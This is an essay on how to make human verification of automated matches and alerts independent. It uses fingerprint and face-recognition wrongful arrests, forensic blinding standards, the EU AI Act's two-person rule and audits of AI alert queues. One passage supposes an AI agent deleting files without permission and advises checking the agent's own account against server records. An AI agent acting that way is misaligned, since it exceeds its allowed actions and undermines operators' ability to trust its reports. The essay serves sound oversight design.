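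Casework may include more easy prints than the tests do, and colleagues may settle doubts before they become formal disputes. The Inspector General also suggests that first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work. Still, if verifiers had regularly reached their own conclusions, they would probably have disagreed more often.

### Doubts inside the laboratory

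At least two other examiners in the unit looked at the prints informally soon after Green's identification. One found the mark unclear and decided he did not have time to complete such a difficult comparison. Green showed the prints to another because he was proud of the match. That examiner saw several differences, including in the upper left part, which he did not think came from a separate touch. He told investigators he might have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing.

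Neither man's doubts changed anything. Both were outside the formal review, and neither had reached a firm conclusion he could defend. The case file would show two people who confirmed the match and no one who doubted it. An organisation that records only verdicts can lose such doubts even when the people who have them are in the same building.

### The Spanish objection

On 13 April the Spanish National Police reported that their comparison of Mayfield's prints was "negativo". Their laboratory used this word for any comparison that did not produce an identification, while the FBI distinguished excluding a person from being unable to decide. The FBI's representative in Madrid had first heard that the finding was inconclusive. American officials therefore had some reason to wonder how strong the objection was.

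Green and Wieners looked at the prints again, but asking the same two people to reconsider mostly tested whether they would admit a mistake. By 15 April the laboratory was telling colleagues that it was "absolutely confident". It learned the basis of the Spanish finding only afterwards. The Inspector General thought that the laboratory should have found out the reasons first and given the prints to an examiner who had not committed to an answer.

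By then the examiners also had background information about Mayfield. FBI agents had learned that he was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, and had contacts with suspected terrorists. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion and legal work probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though the laboratory's overconfidence and the resemblance between the prints mattered more.

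On 21 April Wieners presented the FBI's case to about ten Spanish officials in Madrid. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences they could not accept. Two of the officials later said that the presentation had impressed them but that nobody had agreed with its conclusion. The FBI's representative, who was translating, wrote the next day that all the Spanish staff "seemed satisfied" with the identification. He later acknowledged that at least one had openly disagreed and that the meeting had ended with a promise to re-examine the print.

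The more favourable version reached the court. An early draft of the FBI's sworn statement described the negative report directly. The representative objected to this because his source had supplied the report in confidence, and the final version instead mentioned preliminary findings that were "not consistent" with the FBI's. It added that the Spanish were believed to have been satisfied after the meeting. On 17 May the judge said in court that, as far as he knew, the Spanish had agreed with the FBI after consulting it, although they had correctly objected to its finding.

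Three Spanish teams had re-examined the prints by early May and still found differences they could not reconcile. The former director of the Spanish laboratory says he told the FBI's representative this on 11 or 12 May. The representative denies it, and investigators found no document that confirms either account.

The Spanish examiners rejected the FBI's conclusion even though they had known it throughout and had heard the FBI's best arguments, so reviewers who know an earlier answer can still reject it. They also had less reason to defer, because they worked for another organisation, they had their own investigation to consider, and Mayfield did not resemble their other suspects, who were local Moroccans.

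### The expert whom the defence chose

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect. His lawyers questioned the match, and the judge ordered the government to let an outside expert examine it. The US Attorney's Office gave the defence three names that the FBI laboratory had recommended, and the defence chose Kenneth Moses, who had worked for the San Francisco police crime laboratory for 27 years. On 19 May he testified that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. He called the comparison "quite difficult" but said he had found 16 matching points.

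The Inspector General gave Moses's mistake considerable weight. Moses had no FBI colleague to please, so the error probably did not depend on pressure to agree with a colleague. Partly for this reason, the Inspector General found insufficient evidence that the FBI's verification procedure had prevented Massey from objecting. Some members of an international panel the FBI convened disagreed and thought that knowing the first conclusion had tainted Massey's verification.

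Moses's agreement counts against the idea that office politics explains everything. It is weaker evidence against verification bias, because he too knew that the FBI had made the identification he was reviewing. He had the same image, and the same database search had picked out the man he was comparing it with. Everyone who formally confirmed the match knew that someone had already declared one, so the case cannot show how many of them would have made the same mistake based on the resemblance alone.

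On the day Moses testified, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's. Mayfield went home the next day, after two weeks in custody.

The FBI laboratory did not immediately identify the right man, Daoud, after seeing his print. When Wieners saw the print, he quickly recognised that it fitted the part of the mark that Mayfield's did not, but he kept this to himself because he no longer trusted his own objectivity. Two colleagues suggested that Mayfield had made the lower part of the mark and Daoud the upper part. After working through the night of 23 May, the examiners declared the mark unsuitable for identifying anybody. The laboratory formally identified Daoud in July.

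### When missing evidence supports the match

If the fingerprint match was correct, Mayfield had touched a bag found in Spain, so investigators could test the match by checking where he had been. They found no record that he had travelled abroad in the relevant period, and his passport had expired. The FBI concluded that he might have travelled under a false name with false documents, or touched the bag in the United States before somebody took it to Spain.

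Both theories were possible. But the FBI told the court that false travel documents were likely, and the officials whom the Inspector General questioned could cite no evidence of them, other than the fingerprint match, that was available when they first wrote this. The lack of travel records should have made the match less credible, but investigators instead took the match as evidence of documents that nobody had found.

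The FBI's surveillance and searches added a great deal of information about Mayfield but no second reason to think he had left the print. Many people working on a case can add material to the file like this without testing the original flag.

### Other fingerprint errors

Examiners on both sides had accepted a false match at least once before the Mayfield case. Cole (2005), in *More Than Zero*, a study of fingerprint errors, calls Mayfield's probably the most highly publicised false match ever exposed. According to *Study of faulty fingerprints debunks forensic science 'zero error' claim* (2005), a news report on his research, Cole found 22 publicly known false matches going back to 1920.

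In an earlier case, a man named Cowans received a 35-year sentence for shooting and wounding a police officer in Boston. Slides about the case on NIST's website list a fingerprint match with 16 points, two Boston police examiners, two consultants for the defence and two eyewitnesses. DNA tests later cleared him.

Consultants for the defence have a strong incentive to find a mistake, but they may still repeat it if they begin with a marked-up comparison and the police's conclusion, as Moses did when working from the FBI's identification. Hiring a reviewer from the other side removes loyalty to the first examiner but not the other sources of overlap between the two reviews.

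### A face match in Jacksonville Beach

Several experts compared the prints in the Mayfield case. *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint against police filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida on behalf of Robert Dillon, describes far less checking in a more recent Florida arrest. The complaint presents one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. A police officer photographed the surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. According to the complaint, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these or similar photographs through a state database that held more than 38.5 million images by 2022. He told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that the search had found a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

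A similarity score of 93% measures how alike the software's descriptions of two faces are, not the chance that both pictures show the same person. A large database can contain many strangers with high scores. The ACLU of Florida alleges that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many candidates there were or what the others scored, and that no colleague reviewed the match before the sergeant sent it. Detroit's current rules require two examiners and a supervisor to approve a lead.

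O'Connell did compare the faces, but only after he had received Dillon's name and the score. Dillon recalls him saying by phone that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never checked the footage for the scar.

Another officer then showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager. She had been working that night but was busy and did not hear everything the man said to the girl. More than two months later she picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The warrant request described him as the same man the sergeant had identified by facial recognition. A prosecutor's office received the request and a judge signed the warrant. By then at least five people had handled the identification or approved action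 on it, but the complaint describes only two who compared Dillon's face with the suspect's, one of them from memory.

### Why a line-up can repeat the software's error

The manager's choice was not an independent check on the software's result, even if she had not seen that result. Dillon was in the line-up because face recognition software had picked him for looking like the man on the camera. The police choose the other photographs to look like the suspect, in this case Dillon. An innocent lookalike will therefore often resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does.

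Suppose a witness picks the culprit from six photographs 60% of the time, and still picks somebody 60% of the time when the culprit is absent. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the others do will be chosen 10% of the time, so the witness's choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If the suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness chooses 40% of the time, the choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The software's mistake can spread even to a witness who knows nothing about the software.

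The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half, a witness picked the innocent person from a line-up. In two others, in New Jersey and Maryland, an officer confirmed the match by visual comparison. According to the complaint, the pattern was essentially the same every time: a face match, a visual identification that repeated it, and an arrest without meaningful independent evidence.

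One of the 15 is Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident arrested in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. The complaint's list doesn't identify who checked her match, so it's unclear from the list whether several reviewers agreed or nobody properly looked. It gives more detail about Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina resident whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office wrongly arrested over a car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. His case also involved a line-up that the complaint calls tainted.

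Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on another man caught up in a botched Jacksonville investigation, a 38-year-old whom she calls Nick. She links such arrests to both faulty use of facial recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. The two are hard to separate, because a false match is most harmful when investigators stop looking for evidence against it.

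### Evidence that did not come from the face

O'Connell asked for a search of number-plate readers, and the sheriff's office ran it three days later. Neither of Dillon's vehicles had passed a reader in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The ACLU of Florida alleges that O'Connell left this result out of the warrant application.

The search tested whether Dillon had been in the area, which the software had not selected for. Face-search software has no particular tendency to return people who were in Jacksonville Beach that week. A record of where someone was can therefore expose a lookalike, whereas another person who studies the face may make the same mistake as the software. The search did not prove that Dillon was elsewhere, since plate readers may miss cars and he could have travelled in somebody else's.

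The manager had also told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer whom she had seen several times before. That was unlikely for a man from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, but according to the complaint, the judge heard neither fact. The police never asked McDonald's for older footage or mobile order records, which might have identified the real customer.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The officers' department had a written rule that face recognition results were only leads and that the agency must decide identity for itself. The rule did not specify what evidence that decision required. O'Connell could satisfy a loose reading of the rule by comparing the two faces and arranging a line-up, even though both steps depended on the same resemblance.

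### Why exposed errors give no error rate

These cases show that several people can approve a false flag, but not how often they do. Laboratories usually release an identification only after someone has verified it. Suppose examiners make 100 false identifications. Whether verifiers stop 99 of them or none, every one that reaches court will have a verifier's signature. The share of exposed errors with several signatures therefore does not measure how many errors verification prevents.

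Successful checks are rarely reported in the news. Green searched the databases for at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation and declared no match for any of them. Those decisions are publicly known only because the decision on another print was wrong.

Whether a false match is exposed also depends on luck. Spanish police found documents with Daoud's name after suspects blew themselves up in an apartment, and his fingerprints were already on file because of an immigration offence. Without the documents and the fingerprint record, the FBI might have gone on believing that the print was Mayfield's. Cole estimated that American examiners could make as many as a thousand false matches a year, according to *Study of faulty fingerprints debunks forensic science 'zero error' claim*. Only 22 had come to light in about 85 years. The true number could be well below his estimate and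 still be far higher than the number exposed.

Calculating how often reviewers stop false matches would require the number that reached them and the number they stopped, and public records include neither. Dividing known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would not give a useful rate. The Florida database alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, but many searches lead to no arrest, and some wrongly arrested people may never learn that software had picked them out.

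Even the explanations of a single case need some caution. The experts who reviewed Mayfield's prints afterwards found differences that the original examiners had overlooked or explained away, and concluded that more rigorous work could have prevented the error. But these experts already knew that the match was false, which may have made the differences easier to see. The Inspector General acknowledges that the differences were less obvious to examiners working under pressure.

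## How to arrange reviewers so that each adds information

An organisation can avoid some of the failures in the Mayfield and Dillon cases by controlling what each reviewer sees and when. It can also choose which cases enter the queue, who reviews them and what happens when reviewers disagree. Each of these choices takes staff time or withholds useful information, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

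### What reviewers see, and in what order

Hiding the first reviewer's conclusion from the second has the strongest support. It was associated with far more disagreement between reviewers in firearms casework and with fewer missed cancers in Dutch breast screening. This requires a full second examination, plus clerical work to remove the first reviewer's marks and notes.

Even with the notes removed, a second reviewer may be able to infer the first reviewer's conclusion from the request itself. After a commenter raised a similar concern, the Academy Standards Board added a note to its draft fingerprint recommendations, advising laboratories to avoid policies that let a blind verifier infer the earlier conclusion. In practice, the second reviewer has to receive some cases that the first one dismissed. This adds work but gives the organisation a chance to catch cases that were wrongly dismissed.

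The evidence for hiding the AI's score is thinner. In the simulated face searches, a high score made a face seem more similar to participants but did not make them choose it more often. Gibb and Riemen are concerned about a candidate's rank as well as its score. If the software puts 95% of true matches at the top of the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. The Dutch police have considered removing the score and shuffling the list, but Gibb and Riemen think the idea needs more research.

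Shuffling the list adds comparisons when the true source is in the database. Suppose a list has 15 candidates, and a true match comes first 95% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere below. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match makes about 1.4 comparisons on average, or 8 if the list is shuffled. If the true source is not in the database, a careful examiner has to compare all 15 either way, so shuffling adds no work in the searches where a top-ranked lookalike is most dangerous. An organisation could also keep the original order for the first examiner and shuffle the list only for the second.

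Another option is to delay information instead of withholding it. In *linear sequential unmasking*, a reviewer starts with the evidence in question, then completes and records each stage of the work before receiving the next piece of information. The Dutch police, for example, don't show an examiner the known print until they have analysed the mark. Some examiners also colour-code each feature by how confident they are in it, which makes it easier to spot a feature they doubted until they saw the known print.

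For a flagged face or conversation, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The reviewer receives the original material and a specific question, without the AI's score or any highlighting.
2. The reviewer answers "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and gives the main reasons. The software locks this answer.
3. The software reveals its score and its reason for raising the flag. The reviewer may change the answer, but has to explain why, and the original stays on file.
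4. When both reviewers have finished, they read each other's answers and notes.

In the face-matching experiments, answering before seeing the machine's answer did not stop people from following it, but an organisation that locks reviewers' first answers can count how often they change them to match the machine's. If a reviewer dismisses an alert and then confirms it after seeing the score, the reviewer and the machine initially disagreed, so the organisation should not record the case as an independent confirmation.

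The procedure also requires something to examine besides the score, such as the transactions behind a fraud alert.

### Known non-matches and planted cases

A reviewer who receives a single candidate knows which answer the software proposed. The *filler-control method* hides that answer by mixing the suspect's sample with "fillers", samples the organisation knows do not match, as a line-up mixes a suspect with innocent people.

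In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested this on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students, nearly half of whom had no fingerprint training. Each participant judged eight crime-scene prints, four of which matched the suspect. Some compared each print with the suspect's print alone. Others compared it with the suspect's print and three similar-looking fillers, without knowing which print was the suspect's. If they chose a filler, they immediately learned it was a mistake.

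| | Undergraduates, no fillers | Undergraduates, fillers | Forensic students, no fillers | Forensic students, fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the suspect when the suspect was the source | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched the suspect when the suspect was innocent | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match to the suspect | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Answered "no match" when the suspect was the source | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
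| Answered "no match" when the suspect was innocent | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

Fillers cut false matches to innocent suspects by about two thirds, because participants who wrongly saw a match usually picked a filler. The fillers also drew many participants away from the correct print. With fillers, a match to the suspect was stronger evidence of guilt, and a finding of "no match" was weaker evidence of innocence. Rath and colleagues expected the feedback to reduce overconfidence, but participants who worked with fillers were more overconfident when they declared a match.

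The trade-off is steeper with two reviewers. Suppose both have to choose the suspect for a match to be confirmed, and their errors are otherwise independent. Adding fillers would then reduce the share of innocent suspects that pairs of undergraduates wrongly confirm from 12.7% to 1.7%, but it would also reduce the share of true matches they confirm from 46% to 15%.

Professional examiners would probably lose fewer true matches, since they make far fewer errors than these students. They would also get less feedback, because at the 0.2% false-identification rate in the 2025 fingerprint test, an examiner who compares three fillers per case would choose one only about once in 170 cases.

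Fillers might be more useful for hiding a colleague's choice, though Rath and colleagues did not test this use. A police department like Detroit's could send its second analyst the first analyst's chosen candidate mixed in with several other faces from the gallery. The second analyst would still know that a colleague had picked someone, but not which face.

An organization can also test its reviewers by planting complete cases with known answers in their ordinary work. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, the Houston Forensic Science Center began doing this in 2015. Firearms examiners there know that some cases are tests but not which ones. An examiner who spots a test wins a gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test owes the laboratory's director a dollar.

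Realistic tests are hard to make. Three of 11 firearms examiners spotted planted cases, one because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime. Bullets fired into the laboratory's shooting tank also look cleaner than bullets that have passed through a person and hit a wall. In 2025 Scurich and the laboratory's staff reported that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, accepts that so few examiners may not represent the whole profession. If the finding holds, tests that reviewers recognise are a misleading measure of their everyday work.

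CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, met representatives of seven laboratory systems in 2018 and found significant interest in blind testing but also many obstacles.

Realistic test cases are easier to make from written alerts than from bullets. An organisation can take an old alert with a settled answer, change the names and dates, and send it out again. Somebody outside the review team has to keep a list of these test alerts, so that nobody suspends an account or calls the police over one. The answers need to come from good evidence, because if the original reviewers all made the same mistake, using their verdict as the answer will penalise anyone who notices it.

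Planted cases can show how often each reviewer errs and whether two reviewers share errors. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false alerts. Among 300 planted false alerts, both would wrongly confirm the same alert about three times if their errors were independent, and about ten times if the error correlation were 0.25.

### Choosing reviewers and settling disagreements

Two reviewers with the same training tend to have the same gaps. Amoei and colleagues recommend directing human checks at the ways a particular system fails. For a medical language model, reviewers would look for unsupported citations and for answers that change when the model repeats the task. They would also look closely at rare or unusual illnesses, which are hard for doctors too.

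Using several AI models as reviewers may not provide the variety an organisation wants. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a children's medical support system in which panels of different models agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single model did. The models agreed with one another more than with the doctors.

Two reviewers check each other only if both answer the same question. Suppose an AI agent is flagged for deleting files without permission. If one person establishes what the agent deleted and another decides whether it had permission, each part of the decision has had only one reviewer. For a second check, both people would answer the whole question, preferably from different evidence. One could start from the agent's own account of its work, and the other from the server's record of changes and the operator's written instructions. The number-plate search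 in Robert Dillon's case was valuable for the same reason, because it did not depend on what his face looked like.

When one check has already supported a flag, it may be better to change the kind of check than to repeat it. Yang and colleagues built a program that chooses after each judgement whether to accept a label, have somebody inspect it, ask for a new label, send the case to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with a program that estimated the label's correctness and the bias separately. The guarantee that it chooses the best action assumes that the reviewers' error rates and the strength of the bias's effect on them are already known. The option of leaving a case unresolved is still worth copying, because a rule that requires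 a verdict makes reviewers vote even when they are unsure.

Hiding reviewers' names reduces deference to senior colleagues. A commenter on the American fingerprint recommendations asked for this, and for laboratories to stop routinely pairing the same two examiners. The Academy Standards Board's drafters left both decisions to individual laboratories. Rotating the pairs is probably more dependable than hiding names, because reviewers in a small office may recognise each other's style anyway.

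Rank can still influence the result when reviewers meet to discuss a disagreement. In the firearms study, the higher-status examiner's conclusion was more likely to prevail even when the review had been blind. The Dutch police try to prevent this in their three-person fingerprint panels, where one examiner chairs the discussion temporarily and has no authority over the others. Each examiner presents a completed analysis, and the panel then agrees on which features are reliable enough to use.

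The full Dutch procedure takes eight examiners per case. Gibb and Riemen report that the police often decide not to convene the panel because other prints have already identified the same person. This saves time but leaves the dispute unresolved, so an organisation that wants to know how often its reviewers are wrong should still settle a sample of such cases.

When a clinician and an AI model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to another, independent clinician, because routinely deferring to either side would reduce the independence the site had measured. This arbiter should judge the evidence before reading the competing arguments, and should not know which answer came from the AI. Reviewers also disagree when one confirms a flag and another answers "cannot tell", so these cases need an arbiter too.

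The file should keep a record of any disagreement, even after it is resolved. One commenter asked the Academy Standards Board to require full documentation of group decisions and its disclosure to prosecution and defence. The drafters did not add disclosure but recommended recording the conclusions of every examiner who took part. In the next round, they removed "majority" from their definition of a consensus opinion after a commenter objected that a majority and a consensus are different. The distinction matters to a court because two examiners outvoting a third is weaker evidence than three agreeing. A short form for recording informal doubts would also help, since neither of the FBI colleagues who saw differences in the Mayfield prints left a record of them.

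### The dispute over open verification

ASB 144, the Academy Standards Board's fingerprint recommendations, prompted a long argument about whether verifiers should ever know the first conclusion. In comments due in January 2021, some people asked the board to prohibit open verification in all casework, arguing that knowing the answer undermines the purpose of a second examination. A year later, another commenter pointed out that the board's own manual defines a best practice as the "optimal way" to do something, which open verification is not.

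The drafters refused both times. They replied that ASB 144 already listed circumstances in which open verification would be inappropriate, and that laboratories could adopt stricter rules. OSAC's 2019 draft, on which ASB 144 builds, recommended blind verification in these situations among others:

- a database search has led to only one identification of a particular person
- the case is high-profile
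- several marks left at the same time support an identification only in combination
- poor quality or distortion makes the comparison complex

The drafters defended this as a risk-based approach, in which laboratories should take the most care where errors are most likely. On database searches, they argued that the software selects for resemblance, and that a match is less likely to be wrong if examiners have matched other marks to the same person. Critics answered that the risk depends on how difficult the comparison is, and that a single mark with 100 clear matching features carries no risk. Both arguments have merit, because a database search makes a lookalike more likely, and a lookalike is most likely to fool an examiner when the mark leaves room for doubt.

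Other commenters thought the drafters had gone too far towards blinding. One called the list "dogma" and wanted evidence that blind verification helps before anyone recommended it. The evidence was thin, and OSAC still listed blind verification as a research need in 2025. An opponent of open verification cited Ulery's retests as proof that blinding works better, but those figures compare a different examiner with the original examiner looking again, not a blind verifier with an open one.

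The argument did change what open verification involves. The drafters removed the option of checking a colleague's records instead of doing a new examination. But they rejected a request to hide from the verifier that the candidate came from a database search, saying the request was too prescriptive. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026) is a separate draft on such searches and may still change.

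In 2023 the Academy Standards Board put to a vote an addendum under which laboratories "shall" verify every identification, and it published the addendum in June 2024. The text put to the vote strengthened the requirement for a second examiner but did not add a requirement to blind that examiner.

The best arguments for open verification are that it takes less work than blind verification and lets the verifier criticise more. In the second round, a commenter told the Academy Standards Board that blinding requires someone to remove the case information, assign a new tracking number and add people who have nothing to do with the case. The laboratory also has to send through cases without identifications and return the results to the person who prepared the file. The commenter warned that if the recommendations called for blinding too often, laboratories would decide it took too long and not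 do it at all.

Another commenter objected that a blind verifier learns only whether the conclusion can be repeated, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. The commenter proposed letting the verifier read the notes after recording an answer. This sequential unmasking largely answers the objection, although it does not save any time. The drafters replied that reading the notes belonged to technical review, a separate check that ASB 144 does not cover.

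A laboratory that lacks the resources to blind every verification could blind a random sample. A commenter pointed out that if only high-stakes cases were blinded, verifiers would know which cases were important, and people accused of lesser crimes would get less scrutiny. A random sample avoids both problems and lets the laboratory compare how often blind and open verifiers disagree with the first examiner. If the gap were as wide as in the firearms study, about 40 cases of each kind would usually be enough to detect it, and managers could see how much their open verifiers were relying on the first conclusion. A laboratory could also blind all its high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest, so that verifiers could not assume every blind request was an important case.

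### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers *remote biometric identification*, the use of software to identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This wording is from the European Commission's *Article 14*, as of 27 July 2026.

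The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself just because a second reviewer would be inconvenient. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exceptions could remove the protection from the people who need it most.

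Under the original act, the rule was to apply from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed parts of the act. The Commission proposed it partly to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, and negotiators worked from a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems of this type.

Article 14 does not explain what "separately" means. At a minimum, the word seems to rule out two people examining a match together and signing a joint decision. It does not clearly rule out an open second review, in which the second person knows the first one's conclusion but examines the match again. It cannot require both people to be unaware of the machine's answer throughout, because they have to verify that answer.

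The purpose of the article supports a stricter reading. Human oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks, and the people responsible for it must be able to stay aware of automation bias. A second person who copies the first does little for either aim. But according to a recital to the act (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles), the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic logs of the separate verifications could be sufficient. The act most plausibly requires two examinations but not blinding. Blinding would still be the easiest way for an organisation to prove that the examinations were separate.

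It is uncertain how regulators will check this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two possible approaches. Inspectors could use a checklist, which is cheap but may miss whether oversight works. Or they could test whether the people overseeing the system detect its errors, which takes expertise and money and may have to be repeated in every setting. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

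At the Sydney children's hospital, almost none of the double checks were independent, but a checklist that only counted signatures would not have shown this. A log would be more useful if it also recorded what each person could see when they answered. Software suppliers could build this into their systems.

### How to measure shared errors

Amoei and colleagues describe a *paired-error audit* for a hospital that plans to use a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan before they see the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a standard it chose in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups. The table shows an invented example of 1,000 cases.

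| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The actual figure of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, which gives an error correlation of about 0.10.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This seems too strict as a general rule, because fingerprint examiners who worked separately would also fail it, although they repeated only about one in six of each other's misses. The model in this example repeats a similar share of the clinicians' errors, 16% (1.5 divided by 9.5). It is right in the other 84% of cases where clinicians err, so it could be a valuable check if they took its answers seriously.

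The threshold also requires a very large audit. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even two reviewers whose errors are completely independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Smaller audits usually leave too much uncertainty to rule out an overlap above the limit. Most organisations would do better to report the share of errors that the second reviewer repeats, with its margin of error, and to set a separate limit for the most harmful errors. If serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases will include only about ten cases of serious harm.

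The audit needs a second stage in which the clinicians use the model. The first stage shows what the model could catch if the clinicians' judgement stayed independent, but not whether they will accept its corrections or start copying its mistakes.

The correct answer may be uncertain. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI checker's flags were meaningful. The checker's measured accuracy therefore depended on which specialist supplied the reference answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians first rate cases without seeing the checker's score or one another's ratings, and that the organisation keep these ratings after resolving differences. Some disagreements reflect a mistake, such as overlooking a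 missing instruction, but others, such as whether a note is complete enough, may be reasonable differences of opinion.

The audit should also include the random samples of unflagged cases and of agreements described earlier, and the auditors should not see the verdicts. Extra samples from high-risk groups are useful, but Abou Mrad and colleagues would analyse them separately because pooling them would distort the estimate for the whole queue.

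An audit can become out of date when the software's instructions change, even if the model stays the same. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only an AI checker's instruction raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An organisation should therefore repeat at least part of the audit whenever it changes the instructions.

### A queue of 1,000 alerts

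This example applies these choices to a company whose software raises 1,000 alerts a week about possible misuse of an AI model or unauthorised actions by an AI agent. Fifty alerts are true and 950 are false. A reviewer working without help confirms 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Because some alerts are harder to judge than others, the errors of two separate reviewers have a correlation of 0.25.

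Under both designs, one reviewer examines every alert, spending six minutes on each. Disagreements go to an arbiter, who spends 12 minutes on each and errs 10% of the time. The designs differ in how they use the remaining hours.

In the open design, a second reviewer spends three minutes on each alert and sees the first reviewer's conclusion, but copies that conclusion 70% of the time, roughly the rate that would explain the firearms study. In the blind design, the second reviewer receives all 140 alerts that the first reviewer confirmed, mixed with 200 of the 860 that the first reviewer dismissed, and spends six minutes on each. The company uses the time left over to examine 70 randomly chosen records that the software never flagged.

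| | Open design | Blind design |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 1,000 alerts, 100 hours | 1,000 alerts, 100 hours |
| Second review | 1,000 alerts, 50 hours | 340 alerts, 34 hours |
| Arbitration | 41 alerts, 8 hours | 83 alerts, 17 hours |
| Unflagged records | None | 70 records, 7 hours |
| Total time | 158 hours | 158 hours |
| True alerts upheld, out of 50 | 46 | 45 |
| False alerts upheld, out of 950 | 80 | 39 |
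| Share of upheld alerts that are true | 37% | 54% |

One reviewer working alone would uphold 45 true alerts and 95 false ones in 100 hours. The open design takes another 58 hours, removes 15 of those false alerts and adds about one true alert. The blind design removes 56 false alerts in the same time, so users would face about half as many mistaken suspensions or reports as under the open design.

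The advantage of blinding depends on how often open reviewers copy. At a copying rate of 10%, about the highest that the Miami-Dade fingerprint test makes plausible, the open design would uphold 47 true alerts and 49 false ones. More disagreements would reach the arbiter, bringing the total to 174 hours. The choice between the designs would then be close, so the company should measure copying among its own reviewers before it pays for blinding everywhere.

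If preparing each blind case took three minutes of clerical work, the blind design would need another 17 hours. The company could save most of that time by giving the second reviewer fewer dismissed alerts and dropping the unflagged records, but it would then learn less about what it was missing. A weaker arbiter would matter less. If the arbiter erred on 30% of disputed alerts, the blind design would uphold about 55 false alerts and the open design about 87.

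The example assumes that first reviewers are equally accurate under both designs, so it leaves out any benefit from hiding the AI's score. If seeing a high score makes them more likely to confirm false alerts, showing the score later should improve either design.

A second review of 200 dismissed alerts in a single week is too small a sample to estimate how many true alerts the first reviewers miss. They miss five a week on average, and in about one week in four the sample would include none of them. Over ten weeks the samples would include about 12 missed alerts, which is enough for a rough estimate.

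Unflagged records take even longer to yield a useful estimate. If reviewers examined 70 a week for a year and found no problems, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than one unflagged record in 1,200 contained a problem they would recognise. A service that handles ten million conversations a week could still have more than 8,000 such records each week. Random checks can therefore show whether the software misses a common kind of misuse, but they are a poor way to find a rare one. They also require staff to read the conversations of people who have given no reason for suspicion, so the company should remove names and limit who can see the records.
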